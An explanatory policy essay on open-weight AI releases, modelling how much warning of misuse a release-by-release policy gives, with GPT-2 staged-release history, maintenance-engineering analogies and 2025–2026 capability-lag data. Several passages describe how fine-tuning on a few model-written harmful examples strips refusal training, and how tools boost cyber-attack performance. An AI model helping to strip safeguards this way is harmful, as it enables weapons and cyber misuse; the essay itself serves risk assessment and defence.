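# How Much Warning of Misuse Does a Release-by-Release Open-Weight Policy Give?

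## What is a release-by-release open-weight policy, and what would count as warning?

An open-weight AI model is one whose weights anyone can download. The weights are the numbers that training adjusts, billions of them in a large model, and they determine the model's output for a given input. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own hardware, train it further and pass it on. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Meta have published models this way. Other developers keep their strongest models closed, which means that the weights stay private and customers can use the models only through a website or a programming interface.

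Under a release-by-release policy, a developer or a government judges each open-weight release separately, on current evidence, and stops releases when that evidence suggests they have become too dangerous. Nobody has to decide in advance how dangerous AI will become. But publication is permanent, so the evidence of danger has to appear before a dangerous model is released.

People often call these models open source, but that is not quite accurate because most developers withhold the training data and much of the code. The difference hardly matters for misuse because, as Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) point out in *Beyond the Binary*, access to the weights is what lets someone repurpose a model.

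### Why nobody can undo a release

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, listed five properties that distinguish open models: wider access, easier customisation, the ability to run the model locally, the developer's inability to withdraw it, and the developer's inability to monitor its use. A developer can stop some further downloads by asking hosting sites to take the file down, but people who already have copies can still use them and share them peer to peer. Licence terms don't help much either. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes although the licence forbade it.

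Releasing a model's weights also lets others remove its safeguards. Developers train their models to refuse certain requests, such as help with a weapon, but anyone with the weights can fine-tune the model, meaning train it a little further on examples they choose, until it stops refusing. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint document of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, report that a small number of harmful examples is enough. The attacker doesn't need to collect them, because the model will write them if prompted. One competent team can do this and post the modified model for people who could never have made it. However, running and retraining the largest models takes serious computing power and expertise, which concentrates the risk among well-resourced actors. Filtering hazardous material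 out of the training data also holds up better than refusal training, because fine-tuning can't reactivate a capability the model never learned, though a user can still give the model the missing material at run time.

A developer that keeps its weights private can also monitor how its models are used. In a comment to the US government, OpenAI (2024) described how it and Microsoft had detected and disrupted state-backed hackers who were using GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 to help with cyber operations. If the weights had been public, the hackers could have run the models on their own machines, leaving OpenAI with no activity to monitor and no accounts to close. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes a provider's means of control as "lost permanently" once the weights are released.

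### "Safe for now" as a policy

The clearest official statement of the position is the *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights Report* (2024), from the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA). After 332 public comments, NTIA found too little evidence either to justify restricting open weights or to rule out restrictions permanently. It recommended that the government collect evidence, compare it with thresholds, and act once the risks crossed one, if necessary by restricting access to weights. NTIA favored waiting partly because open weights benefit research and competition, and partly because a ban would cut off much of the evidence needed for a later decision.

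OpenAI argued similarly in its comment. It said that even its most capable models of early 2024 did not rate as especially risky, so losing safeguards in an open release had limited consequences for the time being, though a future model might be different. Tse and colleagues develop the same logic further. In their scheme, a developer sorts each model into a green, yellow or red zone, then publishes it if it is green, restricts or stages its release if it is yellow, and suspends its release if it is red. "Yellow lines" are early indicators that should be triggered before an unacceptable outcome occurs. If a published model turns out to belong in the red zone, the developer can no longer contain it, and mitigation is left to everyone else.

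A policy of this kind can be right about every model published so far and still fail at the next one. NTIA conceded that restrictions work best before a capability has appeared in any open model, that the government lacked the capacity to monitor and respond to many of the risks, and that the evidence for intervening might emerge only after models with the dangerous capability existed or had already been released. Özcan and colleagues likewise expect that people may realise a model has crossed a dangerous threshold only after its release and misuse. So even if present models are safe to publish, the policy still needs somebody to notice in time when that changes.

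### The GPT-2 experiment

For language models, the idea of watching what one release does before making the next goes back to OpenAI's GPT-2. In February 2019 OpenAI announced a model with 1.5 billion parameters (weights) that could write coherent paragraphs, but declined to publish it. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI explained that people might use it to produce deceptive, biased or abusive text at scale. OpenAI released a version with 124 million parameters instead, followed by one with 355 million in May and one with 774 million in August. (These are OpenAI's later counts; it first reported the two smallest as 117 and 345 million.) It released the full model on 5 November, the day The Next Web published *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* (2019).

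This was a small-scale release-by-release policy, which OpenAI called staged release. OpenAI wanted people to have time between stages to examine each model, debate its implications and see the effects of publishing it before a larger one came out. Before the May stage it considered, among other things, how easily various users could generate coherent text with each size, evidence of real-world use, and how soon others would build the same thing. Meanwhile it shared the larger, unpublished versions with outside partners. Cornell University studied whether readers believed the text, a terrorism research centre at the Middlebury Institute studied whether extremists could exploit the model, and the University of Texas at Austin studied whether software could still detect its output after fine-tuning. In August OpenAI said that it planned to publish the full model within a few months, but that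 a partner's finding or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version could change the plan, which gave the policy a stopping condition.

Nothing stopped the staged release of GPT-2. When OpenAI released the full model, it reported that people in Cornell's survey gave the model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter version and 6.07 for the 355-million one. OpenAI cited the small size of the last increase as a reason to go ahead. The Middlebury team had shown that fine-tuned versions could generate propaganda for four extremist ideologies. A detector caught about 95% of the full model's output, which OpenAI thought was too low for the detector to be used on its own; in August it had suggested that a working system would need 99.9% or better. OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence" of actual misuse, but admitted that it could not be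 aware of every threat.

GPT-2 is an unusually favorable precedent for the policy because the full model existed from the start. OpenAI and its partners could test the 1.5-billion-parameter version while the public had only the smaller ones, so they could measure what the final release would add before making it. A developer deciding on this year's release usually has no copy of next year's model to test. The absence of observed misuse is also weak evidence, because developers can see little of what people do with downloaded weights. And OpenAI controlled only its own releases. By August it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and Nvidia had trained a version with 8.3 billion parameters; by November other developers had published larger language models. If OpenAI had found something alarming in October, withholding the full model might have achieved very little.

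OpenAI did not repeat the staged release with GPT-3 in 2020. It offered that model through its own servers, partly for the revenue and partly because, as OpenAI later recalled, it could not adjust access to an open model that turned out to have harmful uses. The GPT-2 release also did not establish how long the gaps between stages should be. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) found no standard length and noted that substantial research on social effects takes at least weeks and sometimes years. A gap can also end early, as it did in 2022 when Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion through a hosted service before publishing the weights, and the weights leaked after 12 days.

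### Warning time and response time

A release-by-release policy works only if the warning time is at least as long as the response time. Warning time is the time from when somebody recognises a danger to when a model too dangerous to release would come out. Response time is how long it takes to act on the warning by halting releases, patching systems or changing rules.

Suppose testers recognise in March that open models are close to letting novices break into a common kind of industrial controller, and the first one that can do this is due for release in June. The warning time is three months. If operators need five months to patch their controllers, the warning comes too late, even if it is accurate.

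Warning time starts when someone recognizes a dangerous trend, so the time before anyone notices doesn't count. It ends when any developer publishes a dangerous model. As with GPT-2, one company can freely publish, with minimal evaluation, what another considers too dangerous. A developer may be able to halt its own release in an afternoon, but the response time also includes persuading or compelling all the others, which could take much longer. If the danger is recognized only after the model is out, there is no warning time and only damage control is possible.

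Some responses aim to protect society against misuse without changing the releases themselves. OpenAI proposed better screening of orders for synthetic DNA, and early access to new models for operators of critical infrastructure so that they could strengthen their defences. Because such measures take time to organise, OpenAI also suggested that developers tell the people affected before widely releasing a model that poses severe risks.

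### Where a warning could come from

Developers can test a model before they publish it. For an open-weight model, the test has to cover what an attacker could make of the weights, so it should include fine-tuning the model for harm and giving it tools. Drawing out the most a model can do is called elicitation, and a test with weak elicitation can make a model look safer than it is. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canada's House of Commons that existing tests can show an AI system to be dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". Zhang gives the example of Anthropic, which in February 2026, after extensive testing, could not confidently rule out that its model Claude Opus 4.6 could help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction. Anyone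 who plans to stop releasing weights when the evidence turns bad has to decide beforehand how to treat an inconclusive result like that.

Misuse after release is more convincing evidence than any test, but it comes when the model is already public, so the warning can only apply to later models. Misuse is also hard to detect. Tse and colleagues suggest indirect signals, such as abuse of comparable hosted models, publicly posted altered copies, and incident reports shared between developers, but concede that these do not fully solve the problem. A quiet period after a release may mean that the model is harmless, that nobody has tried to misuse it yet, or that misuse has gone unnoticed.

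Closed models can give the earliest warning, but only of capabilities they reach before open models do. If a closed model acquires a dangerous skill, open models will probably acquire it later. NTIA therefore treated closed models as a "leading indicator" and called the interval until open models catch up the "policymaking runway". AISI describes this interval as time for defenders with access to the best closed systems to prepare. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) infers from closed developers' reports of approaching critical risk thresholds that open models could soon cross them. The actual warning is shorter than the runway, though, unless someone recognises the capability as soon as the closed model has it.

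### Marginal risk and the ECI scale

Debates about open weights usually judge danger by marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what existing models and tools already make possible. A model that explains only what a web search would explain adds little, however alarming its answers look. Kapoor and colleagues, who worked out the framework for open models, surveyed research on seven kinds of misuse, from scams to bioweapons, and found that most past studies had not clearly assessed marginal risk. One difficulty is the baseline, which Zhang notes is often hard to establish. The baseline also changes, because every published model adds to what is already available, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cautions that small increases in risk can add up to a substantial one.

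For general capability, as distinct from danger, a convenient yardstick is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, which combines results from 41 benchmarks, or standard tests, into one scale. Epoch AI assumes that a model's expected score on a benchmark is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha (C-D)}}$$

where C is the model's capability (its ECI), D the benchmark's difficulty and α how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. Fitting all of these together makes models comparable even when they took different tests. Two models fix the scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and every other score comes with a 90% credible interval.

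Only differences on the scale are meaningful. A rise from 140 to 150 corresponds to an increase in expected score from 25% to 72% on the ARC-AGI benchmark and from 39% to 59% on WeirdML. According to Epoch AI, when the index was new, a five-point rise corresponded to roughly a doubling of the length of task that models could complete, as measured by the evaluation group METR. The index can badly underrate a specialised model that is very capable in its own field. There is also some evidence that open-weight developers tune their models to benchmarks more aggressively than closed developers do. If so, the index understates the gap between open and closed models. A separate Cyber ECI, which draws on many security benchmarks that the general index leaves out, comes closer to measuring danger.

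## How do step size, release interval and measurement delay add up to a warning time?

The simple arithmetic model below shows how warning time depends on the size and frequency of releases and on how quickly evidence arrives. It is an original illustration, not an established result, and it assumes that progress is much smoother than it really is. It still helps work out what developers gain by releasing more often.

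### The inequality

Suppose that the capability of the best model open-weight developers could publish rises at a steady rate g, and that they publish at least once every D months. If they wait the full D months, the capability step from one release to the next is

$$s = gD$$

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) uses the same relation in reverse to measure progress, dividing the difference between two models' scores by the time between their releases.

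Misuse first becomes visible at capability level A. The first sign might be a handful of confirmed attacks, or a trial in which amateurs get real help from a model. At level B, releasing the weights becomes unacceptable. A and B roughly correspond to the yellow and red lines that Tse and colleagues propose. B is probably lower than the equivalent level for a hosted model, because open weights can multiply the expected harm in Anterola and colleagues' risk model.

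Capability takes (B − A)/g months to rise from A to B. Four delays have to fit inside that time.

1. Tests cannot detect a difference smaller than d, so nobody can tell that a model has passed A until it is d points above it. Capability takes d/g months to rise that far.
2. By then, developers may have only just published a model that fell slightly short. In the worst case, the first model that anyone could recognise as dangerous comes out D months later.
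3. Evidence about that model takes L months to arrive.
4. The response takes R months.

Releases therefore stop d/g + D + L + R months after capability reached A. In the worst case some developer publishes a model at the very moment capability reaches B, so the policy stops in time only if

$$\frac{B-A}{g} \;\ge\; D + L + R + \frac{d}{g}$$

Moving everything except R to the left-hand side gives the warning time:

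$$\text{warning time} = \frac{B-A}{g} - D - L - \frac{d}{g} \;\ge\; R$$

D is the longest possible wait for an observation point, meaning a release whose effects people can learn from. The average wait is half as long, since capability is as likely to pass A + d early in the interval as late. L is the evaluation delay, which is the time it takes to test a published model properly, or for criminals to start using it and investigators to trace what they did. R is the response time. Capability keeps rising during both L and R.

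The last term, d/g, converts the coarseness of a test into months. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) recommends tests that capture gradual improvement, for example by counting the milestones a model reaches within a task, over pass-or-fail tests. A pass-or-fail test has a large d because a model can improve a great deal before the result changes.

The inequality describes a worst case, and a single developer with a fixed timetable could sometimes manage with less than it requires. If releases came exactly every six months and L + R were exactly six months, the halt would take effect as the next release fell due, and the D term would drop out. But if the response overran by a day, the next model would already be public and the full requirement would apply again. When several developers choose their own dates, counting D in full is safer.

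*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) compares the interval between consequential capability changes with the time needed to assess and respond to them. This comparison is simpler because it leaves out the gap between A and B, and the paper notes that an interval shorter than the response time does not prove that safeguards are inadequate. The size of each change and the existing safety margin also matter. In the inequality above, the policy can still work when releases come every month and evidence and response together take six months, if A and B are far enough apart.

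### A worked example

Let g be 14 ECI points a year, d be 2 points, and L and R be three months each. This growth rate is realistic for open-weight models. In Epoch AI's data, scores rose by 14 points a year from DeepSeek-V3 (133.1, December 2024) to Kimi K2.6 (151.6, April 2026). The rate depends on the starting model, and is only about 8 points a year when measured from Alibaba's Qwen3 model of July 2025.

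Two points is also a plausible resolution for a test of general capability. Epoch AI estimates that in early 2026 open models trailed closed ones by four months if being statistically close counted as catching up, and by six months if their estimated score had to be higher. The measurement tolerance therefore accounted for two months, close to the 1.7 months that d/g gives in the example. The three-month figures for L and R are just round numbers.

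| Release interval (D) | Capability step (gD) | Evidence and response (L + R) | Time needed from A to B | Gap needed between A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 7.0 points | 6 months | 13.7 months | 16.0 points |
| 2 months | 2.3 points | 6 months | 9.7 months | 11.3 points |
| 1 month | 1.2 points | 6 months | 8.7 months | 10.2 points |
| 2 months | 2.3 points | 3 months | 6.7 months | 7.8 points |

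Moving from half-yearly to two-monthly releases saves four months, and moving from there to monthly releases saves only one more. Even if developers published continuously (D = 0), the policy would still need 7.7 months, because more frequent releases don't speed up the evidence or the response. Halving L and R while keeping two-monthly releases saves three months, three times as much as moving to monthly releases.

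The final column is the same inequality in points instead of months:

$$B - A \;\ge\; s + g(L+R) + d$$

In the first three rows, capability rises by g(L + R) = 7 points in the six months between the release that reveals the danger and the halt, whether in one large step or several small ones. With monthly releases, developers would permanently release five more models in that time, before anyone had acted on the evidence from the first.

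Monthly steps in this example are also too small for tests to detect, since each is 1.2 points and tests can only resolve differences of 2 points. A developer who compared each new model only with its predecessor could truthfully report every month that it had detected no increase in danger, while capability rose by 14 points over the year. Comparing new models with a fixed or much older reference solves this problem. Anterola and colleagues do something like this in their proposed threshold for unusually fast progress, measuring from an earlier model if a company's last two leading models came out less than three months apart.

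If five points on the index still meant roughly a doubling in the length of task that models can complete, a gap of 16 points would be about a ninefold increase and 7.8 points about a threefold one. With half-yearly releases, misuse would therefore have to become visible while models could handle only tasks about a ninth as long as those that make a release unacceptable, a condition that may be hard to meet. Epoch AI also cautions that other things people care about need not rise in proportion to the index, so danger could go from barely visible to severe within a few points.

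### The P-F interval in machine maintenance

Maintenance engineers have a similar problem with parts that wear out. A crack usually becomes detectable some time before the part breaks. Engineers use this time, called the P-F interval (from potential failure to functional failure), to decide how often to inspect. The UK government's *JAP(D) 100C-22*, a maintenance manual for military aircraft, requires the P-F interval minus the inspection interval to be long enough to prevent the failure or reduce its consequences.

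For open-weight models, P is the level A + d, at which people can first detect the danger, F is level B, and each release is an inspection. The P-F interval is then (B − A − d)/g, and the engineers' rule becomes

$$\frac{B-A-d}{g} - D \;\ge\; L + R$$

which is the warning-time inequality rearranged.

The UK government requires inspections at less than half the P-F interval where a failure would threaten safety or the environment. In the worked example, half-yearly releases with the minimum gap have a P-F interval of 12 months, so they just fail this stricter rule because six months is exactly half. Two-monthly releases pass comfortably because two months is only a quarter of their eight-month P-F interval.

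Engineers can also lengthen the P-F interval by finding faults earlier, for instance with thermography. Closed models could similarly give earlier warning. If a danger appeared in closed models four months before it appeared in open ones, then with a release every two months, the requirement would fall from 9.7 months to 5.7, provided that closed models came out as often as open ones and people studied them as quickly.

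Inspections sometimes miss a fault, which the basic inequality ignores. NAVAIR, the US Navy's Naval Air Systems Command, has a formula for this in its maintenance guidelines. If one inspection detects an existing fault with probability θ, and the acceptable probability of missing it altogether is P<sub>acc</sub>, the number of inspections that must fit within the P-F interval is

$$n = \frac{\ln P_{acc}}{\ln(1-\theta)}$$

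Gary West, in Reliabilityweb's *RCM On-Condition Task Interval Determination*, applied the formula to a structure held together by 12 bolts, where the loss of any four could cause a fatal collapse. Suppose that collapse comes two years after the first bolt starts to loosen, an inspector notices a loose bolt 90% of the time, and the owner accepts a risk of one in 100,000. The formula gives five inspections in two years, or one about every five months. The usual rule of inspecting at half the P-F interval would allow a year between inspections.

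The same formula makes a stronger case for frequent releases if a single release might not expose the danger. Suppose each release above A + d has a 90% chance of exposing it, and people will accept a 1% chance of missing it. They then need two observation points instead of one, so 2D replaces D in the inequality. The time needed rises to 19.7 months with releases every six months, but only to 11.7 months with releases every two months and 9.7 months with monthly releases.

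However, this calculation treats each miss as independent of the others. If testers apply the same flawed test to a series of similar models, they will probably miss the same danger each time, and extra releases will do little to improve the chance of catching it.

### Uneven steps

Real progress is uneven. Anterola and colleagues give an example using Anthropic's own version of the ECI, whose scores are not directly comparable with the public ones. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, scored 152. Sixty-one days later, Anthropic published the system card (a report on a model's abilities and risks) for Claude Mythos Preview, which scored 161. Between Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's models had improved by about 16 points a year, which would be less than 3 points in 61 days. Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview were both closed, but open-weight models could make a similar jump.

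When steps vary, the largest plausible step has to replace s:

$$B - A \;\ge\; s_{max} + g(L+R) + d$$

Suppose open models normally come out every two months and improve by 2.3 points each time, but one improves by 9. The gap needed rises from 11.3 points to 18, which is more than the gap needed for half-yearly releases with even steps. A developer can't rely on a history of small steps, because the worst case depends on the largest step. Even 18 points could be too few, since a second large step might come while people were still investigating the first. A stricter inequality would replace g(L + R) with the largest plausible rise in any period of length L + R.

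If one step can exceed B − A − d, a model above B may directly follow one just below the detectable level. With no release in between to learn from, even an instant response to the evidence would come too late.

Engineers handle variation just as conservatively. When P-F intervals differ between parts, the UK government bases inspections on the shortest likely interval rather than the average.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises Google DeepMind on similar grounds. The company had committed to run its tests, at a minimum, when it first deployed a model externally or when a model showed a material increase in performance. Under the second trigger, a jump in performance may already be too large for safeguards to handle by the time anyone notices it. The review recommended testing at regular, frequent intervals instead.

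Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*, from 2024, had set more definite intervals. The company aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute, a measure of training effort that also counts better algorithms, and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning. The compute rule helps with uneven steps because faster scaling triggers earlier tests, while under a calendar rule alone it would widen the step between tests. But the compute rule only works for a company that can test models while it is still building them. Outsiders who wait for an open-weight release can't control how large the next step will be.

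### Known and unknown danger levels

The argument so far assumes that people learn about danger from models that are already public. If developers know where B lies and have a test that can measure a model against it, they can check each model before publishing it. The requirement is then only

$$C + d < B$$

where C is the capability of the finished model. Step size no longer decides whether the developer crosses the line. A model that scores 30 points above its predecessor fails the test just as surely as one that scores 3 points above, and the developer keeps the weights private in both cases. L and R drop out as well, because the evidence arrives before publication and the response is simply not to upload the file.

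Warning time still matters because other developers may reach the same level a few months later and publish their weights. Operators of hospitals or power grids need time to prepare for that, and a large step gives them less.

Developers of closed models already allow for warning time when they test. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* explains that they cannot run dangerous-capability tests constantly, so they set an alert level below the danger threshold. They measure this safety buffer in effective compute or months of progress, and make it large enough to leave time to prepare safeguards before a model reaches the threshold. The buffer serves the same purpose as the gap between A and B, except that the developer chooses A instead of waiting for misuse to reveal it.

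But all this depends on knowing B, and developers may not. Google DeepMind gives the example of a threshold defined by whether a model could meaningfully help an amateur develop a biological weapon. Before testing for that, developers have to decide which weapons count and how much help is meaningful. They also can't ask amateurs to build the weapon, so they have to use substitutes such as multiple-choice questions about making a pathogen. B can also move as society's defences change.

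With open weights, there is the added problem that C can rise after publication. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* cites work by Glazunov and Brand, who improved a model's performance on a cybersecurity benchmark by up to 20 times by giving it tools, letting it reason in steps and using other techniques. If someone finds a similar improvement after a developer publishes the weights, a model that was safely below B when tested may no longer be. The developer therefore needs a margin for future elicitation as well as for test error.

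How well B can be estimated depends on the type of misuse. For cyberattacks, Anterola and colleagues could build a provisional estimate from damage figures and from tests in which AI agents attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network, and they could correct it as more incidents occurred. For biological weapons, they found no defensible threshold. Successful sophisticated attacks are so rare that the number of attempts, the chance of success and the harm caused all have to come from expert judgment, which can't be checked against a record of attacks. A developer might therefore be able to run a meaningful pre-release check for cyberattacks but still have to guess about biological weapons.

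If B is unknown, a release-by-release policy can end up finding it by publishing stronger models until one causes serious harm. NAVAIR prohibits the equivalent for aircraft parts. Its engineers may measure how fast a crack grows in service, provided the part never reaches failure, but they may not use aircraft in operation to find the point of failure when safety is at stake. They can find that point by breaking parts in a laboratory. They also may not keep a part in service longer merely because no such part has failed by its scheduled removal age, since that would reduce the safety margin the age limit was meant to provide.

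A run of harmless open-weight releases is weak evidence for the same reason. If observers are confident that the latest model has caused no serious harm, they can infer that B is probably higher than that model's capability, but not whether it is 2 points higher or 20. Engineers can measure a P-F interval on spare parts, and the UK government accepts inspection based on that interval only where it is measurable. Nobody has measured B − A for AI misuse in a comparable way. When no inspection can make a risk acceptable, NAVAIR redesigns the part or restricts how crews use it.

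### If frequent release speeds up progress

The comparison between release schedules holds g fixed, but publishing more often might speed up progress. Other developers can build on each set of weights, and a developer that publishes more often gets feedback from users sooner. The size of this effect is uncertain, but the inequality shows how large it would have to be to cancel the benefit of a shorter interval.

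With monthly releases and growth (g) of 16 points a year, A and B have to be 11.3 points apart, the same gap that two-monthly releases need at 14 points a year. So if switching from two-monthly to monthly releases raised g by more than about 14%, the policy would need a wider gap than before, even though each release was smaller. Switching from half-yearly to two-monthly releases would reduce the required gap unless g rose by at least half, to 21 points a year or more.

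In general, a change from interval D₁ to a shorter interval D₂ helps only if g rises by a factor smaller than

$$\frac{D_1 + L + R}{D_2 + L + R}$$

This ratio gets closer to one as evidence and response get slower. If L and R each took six months, switching from a release every two months to one every month would be counterproductive once it sped up progress by about 8%.

Faster progress also does more damage when institutions are slow, because capability rises further during each month of investigation or patching. Anterola and colleagues expect faster progress to worsen all misuse risks because defences may struggle to keep up with the threats that newer models create. The effect would be smaller if defenders used the same models to test releases and repair software sooner, since that would shorten L and R as well.

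## How often do open-weight models ship, and how far do they trail closed ones?

The worked example used releases every six, two or one months. Epoch AI's release dates and ECI scores, as of 1 September 2026, show which interval is realistic. The table lists the main open-weight releases since DeepSeek-R1. Moonshot makes the Kimi models, Z.ai the GLM models and Alibaba the Qwen models.

| Weights available | Model | Developer | ECI | New open-weight record? |
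|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Jan 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 139.7 | Yes |
| 24 Mar 2025 | DeepSeek-V3 (update) | DeepSeek | 137.1 | No |
| 6 Apr 2025 | Llama 4 Maverick | Meta | 133.0 | No |
| 28 Apr 2025 | Qwen3-235B | Alibaba | 139.6 | No |
| 28 May 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 (update) | DeepSeek | 142.0 | Yes |
| 12 Jul 2025 | Kimi K2 | Moonshot | 140.6 | No |
| 25 Jul 2025 | Qwen3-235B Thinking | Alibaba | 144.8 | Yes |
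| 5 Aug 2025 | gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI | 140.7 | No |
| 29 Sep 2025 | DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | DeepSeek | 145.0 | Yes |
| 30 Sep 2025 | GLM-4.6 | Z.ai | 141.3 | No |
| 6 Nov 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot | 146.1 | Yes |
| 1 Dec 2025 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | DeepSeek | 146.5 | Yes |
| 22 Dec 2025 | GLM-4.7 | Z.ai | 143.9 | No |
| 27 Jan 2026 | Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot | 148.2 | Yes |
| 11 Feb 2026 | GLM-5 | Z.ai | 146.2 | No |
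| 16 Feb 2026 | Qwen 3.5 (score of hosted version) | Alibaba | 147.2 | No |
| 2 Apr 2026 | Gemma 4 31B | Google DeepMind | 142.4 | No |
| 7 Apr 2026 | GLM-5.1 | Z.ai | 150.9 | Yes |
| 20 Apr 2026 | Kimi K2.6 | Moonshot | 151.0 | Yes |
| 24 Apr 2026 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | DeepSeek | 149.2 | No |
| 16 Jun 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Z.ai | 152.0 | Yes |
| End of Jul 2026 | Kimi K3 | Moonshot | 157.3 | Yes |
| Aug 2026 (announced) | GLM-5.3 | Z.ai | – | – |
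| 4 Nov 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | – | – |
| 1 Dec 2026 | Ergo | Amazon | – | – |

Moonshot first offered Kimi K3 as a hosted service on 16 July and scheduled the release of its weights for the end of the month, so the table uses the later date. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the November and December dates. Scores shift a little whenever Epoch AI adds results, so Kimi K2.6 has 151.0 here and 151.6 in the spring data quoted earlier.

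A developer typically releases a notable open model every two to three months. Z.ai averaged 65 days between releases from GLM-4.6 to GLM-5.2, DeepSeek 92 days from R1 to V4-Pro, and Moonshot 96 days from Kimi K2 to Kimi K3.1 Pro. Alibaba's pace is harder to measure because it publishes the weights of some Qwen models and keeps others, such as Qwen3-Max, closed. American companies release open models less regularly, and none of their models has set a record in Epoch AI's data since DeepSeek-R1.

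The field as a whole moves faster. The 22 models that came out by the end of July 2026 were 26 days apart on average. Half of them raised the best open-weight score, so a new record arrived about every 55 days. Some of the margins were too small to be meaningful (Kimi K2.6 beat GLM-5.1 by 0.15 points). Counting only records at least two points above the last one counted doubles the interval to about 110 days. Minor releases almost never set a record. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, which uses a different index, found that 23 of 324 open models set records.

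The warning-time inequality depends on the longest wait for a new record, not the average. From June 2025 to July 2026, the longest wait was 70 days, between Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5.1. Earlier, DeepSeek-R1 had held the record for 128 days. The two-month rows of the worked example are therefore the realistic ones, though there is some risk of a longer gap.

### Nobody controls the interval

Four companies set the 11 records in the table: DeepSeek and Moonshot set four each, Z.ai two and Alibaba one. If Moonshot had found something alarming in 2025 and never published another model, the open-weight record on 16 June 2026 would still have been 152.0, held by Z.ai's GLM-5.2. This assumes Z.ai could have built the same model without Moonshot's work to learn from.

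One developer can shorten the time between open-weight releases across the field, as Moonshot did when it published Kimi K3 six weeks after GLM-5.2, but it can't lengthen that time unless the others also wait. A six-month pause by one cautious company therefore doesn't give the world six months to study the last model before another arrives.

Other developers' releases also make it harder for a developer to learn from one of its own models before releasing the next. Moonshot released Kimi K3 about three months after Kimi K2.6, which might have been long enough to see some of K2.6's effects before deciding on K3. But DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.2 came out in between. An investigator who found an attack in July would have had to work out which of several models the attacker used, and the new models had already changed the baseline for Kimi K3's marginal risk.

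### The lag in general capability

In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that open models had trailed closed ones by an average of 3.5 months since January 2023, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. It measured how long open models took to match the best closed models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The average gap in score was 7 points, with an interval of 0 to 14. Epoch counted an open model as having caught up if the remaining difference in score was not statistically significant. DeepSeek-V2, for example, counted as matching GPT-4 after about 14 months, with a score of 125 against 126. Sometimes there was no gap. In 2024, Llama 3.1-405B was level with the best closed model until OpenAI released o1-mini.

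For its May 2026 estimate, Epoch AI took the best open model on each day from 1 January to 28 May and looked back for the last day on which the best closed model was not significantly better. The lag averaged four months, or six without the allowance for statistical ties, and the average gap was 8 points (90% interval 7 to 11). The earlier estimate of three months covers a different period and uses a different average, so the increase is only weak evidence that open models fell further behind.

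Raschka measured the lag in days, using the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, a scale built for comparing models over time. He counted from the first day a publicly available closed model had scored at least as high as the open model to the day the open model's weights became public. DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind, Kimi K3 95, Kimi K3.1 Pro 64 and Amazon's Ergo 175. Lags measured at release somewhat understate how far open models trail, because the best open model falls another day behind every day until a better one replaces it. By 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind. With a new record every 55 days, a lag measured on release day should be about four weeks shorter than an average over all days.

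*How far behind are open models?* estimates a much longer lag. For score thresholds on 17 benchmarks, it measured the time between the first closed model to reach each threshold and the first open one. The lag was four to six months on public benchmarks, but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers can't easily see. This difference fits the earlier evidence that open-weight developers tune their models to benchmarks. According to Interconnects AI, a newsletter on open models, Chinese labs can keep up wherever somebody can turn a test into a training environment. Part of the difference may be a measurement error, though, because evaluators often run open models through third-party hosts to protect private questions, and faulty hosting can lower the scores.

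### The lag in cyber capability

General scores are only a proxy for danger, so the cyber measurements matter more here. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. The four-month and seven-month figures come from different kinds of test.

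The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks in areas such as reverse engineering and cryptography, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. For the upper figure, AISI tested models on simulated networks. In one test, a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. It finished about level with Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI could not tell whether GLM-5.2 lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to sustain a long plan.

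AISI gave more weight to the short tasks because it had only a few simulated networks. It also made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open models, so the true lag may be slightly shorter. The capability lag also does not account for cost. One long attack run cost roughly $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, so an attacker with a weaker open model can afford many more attempts.

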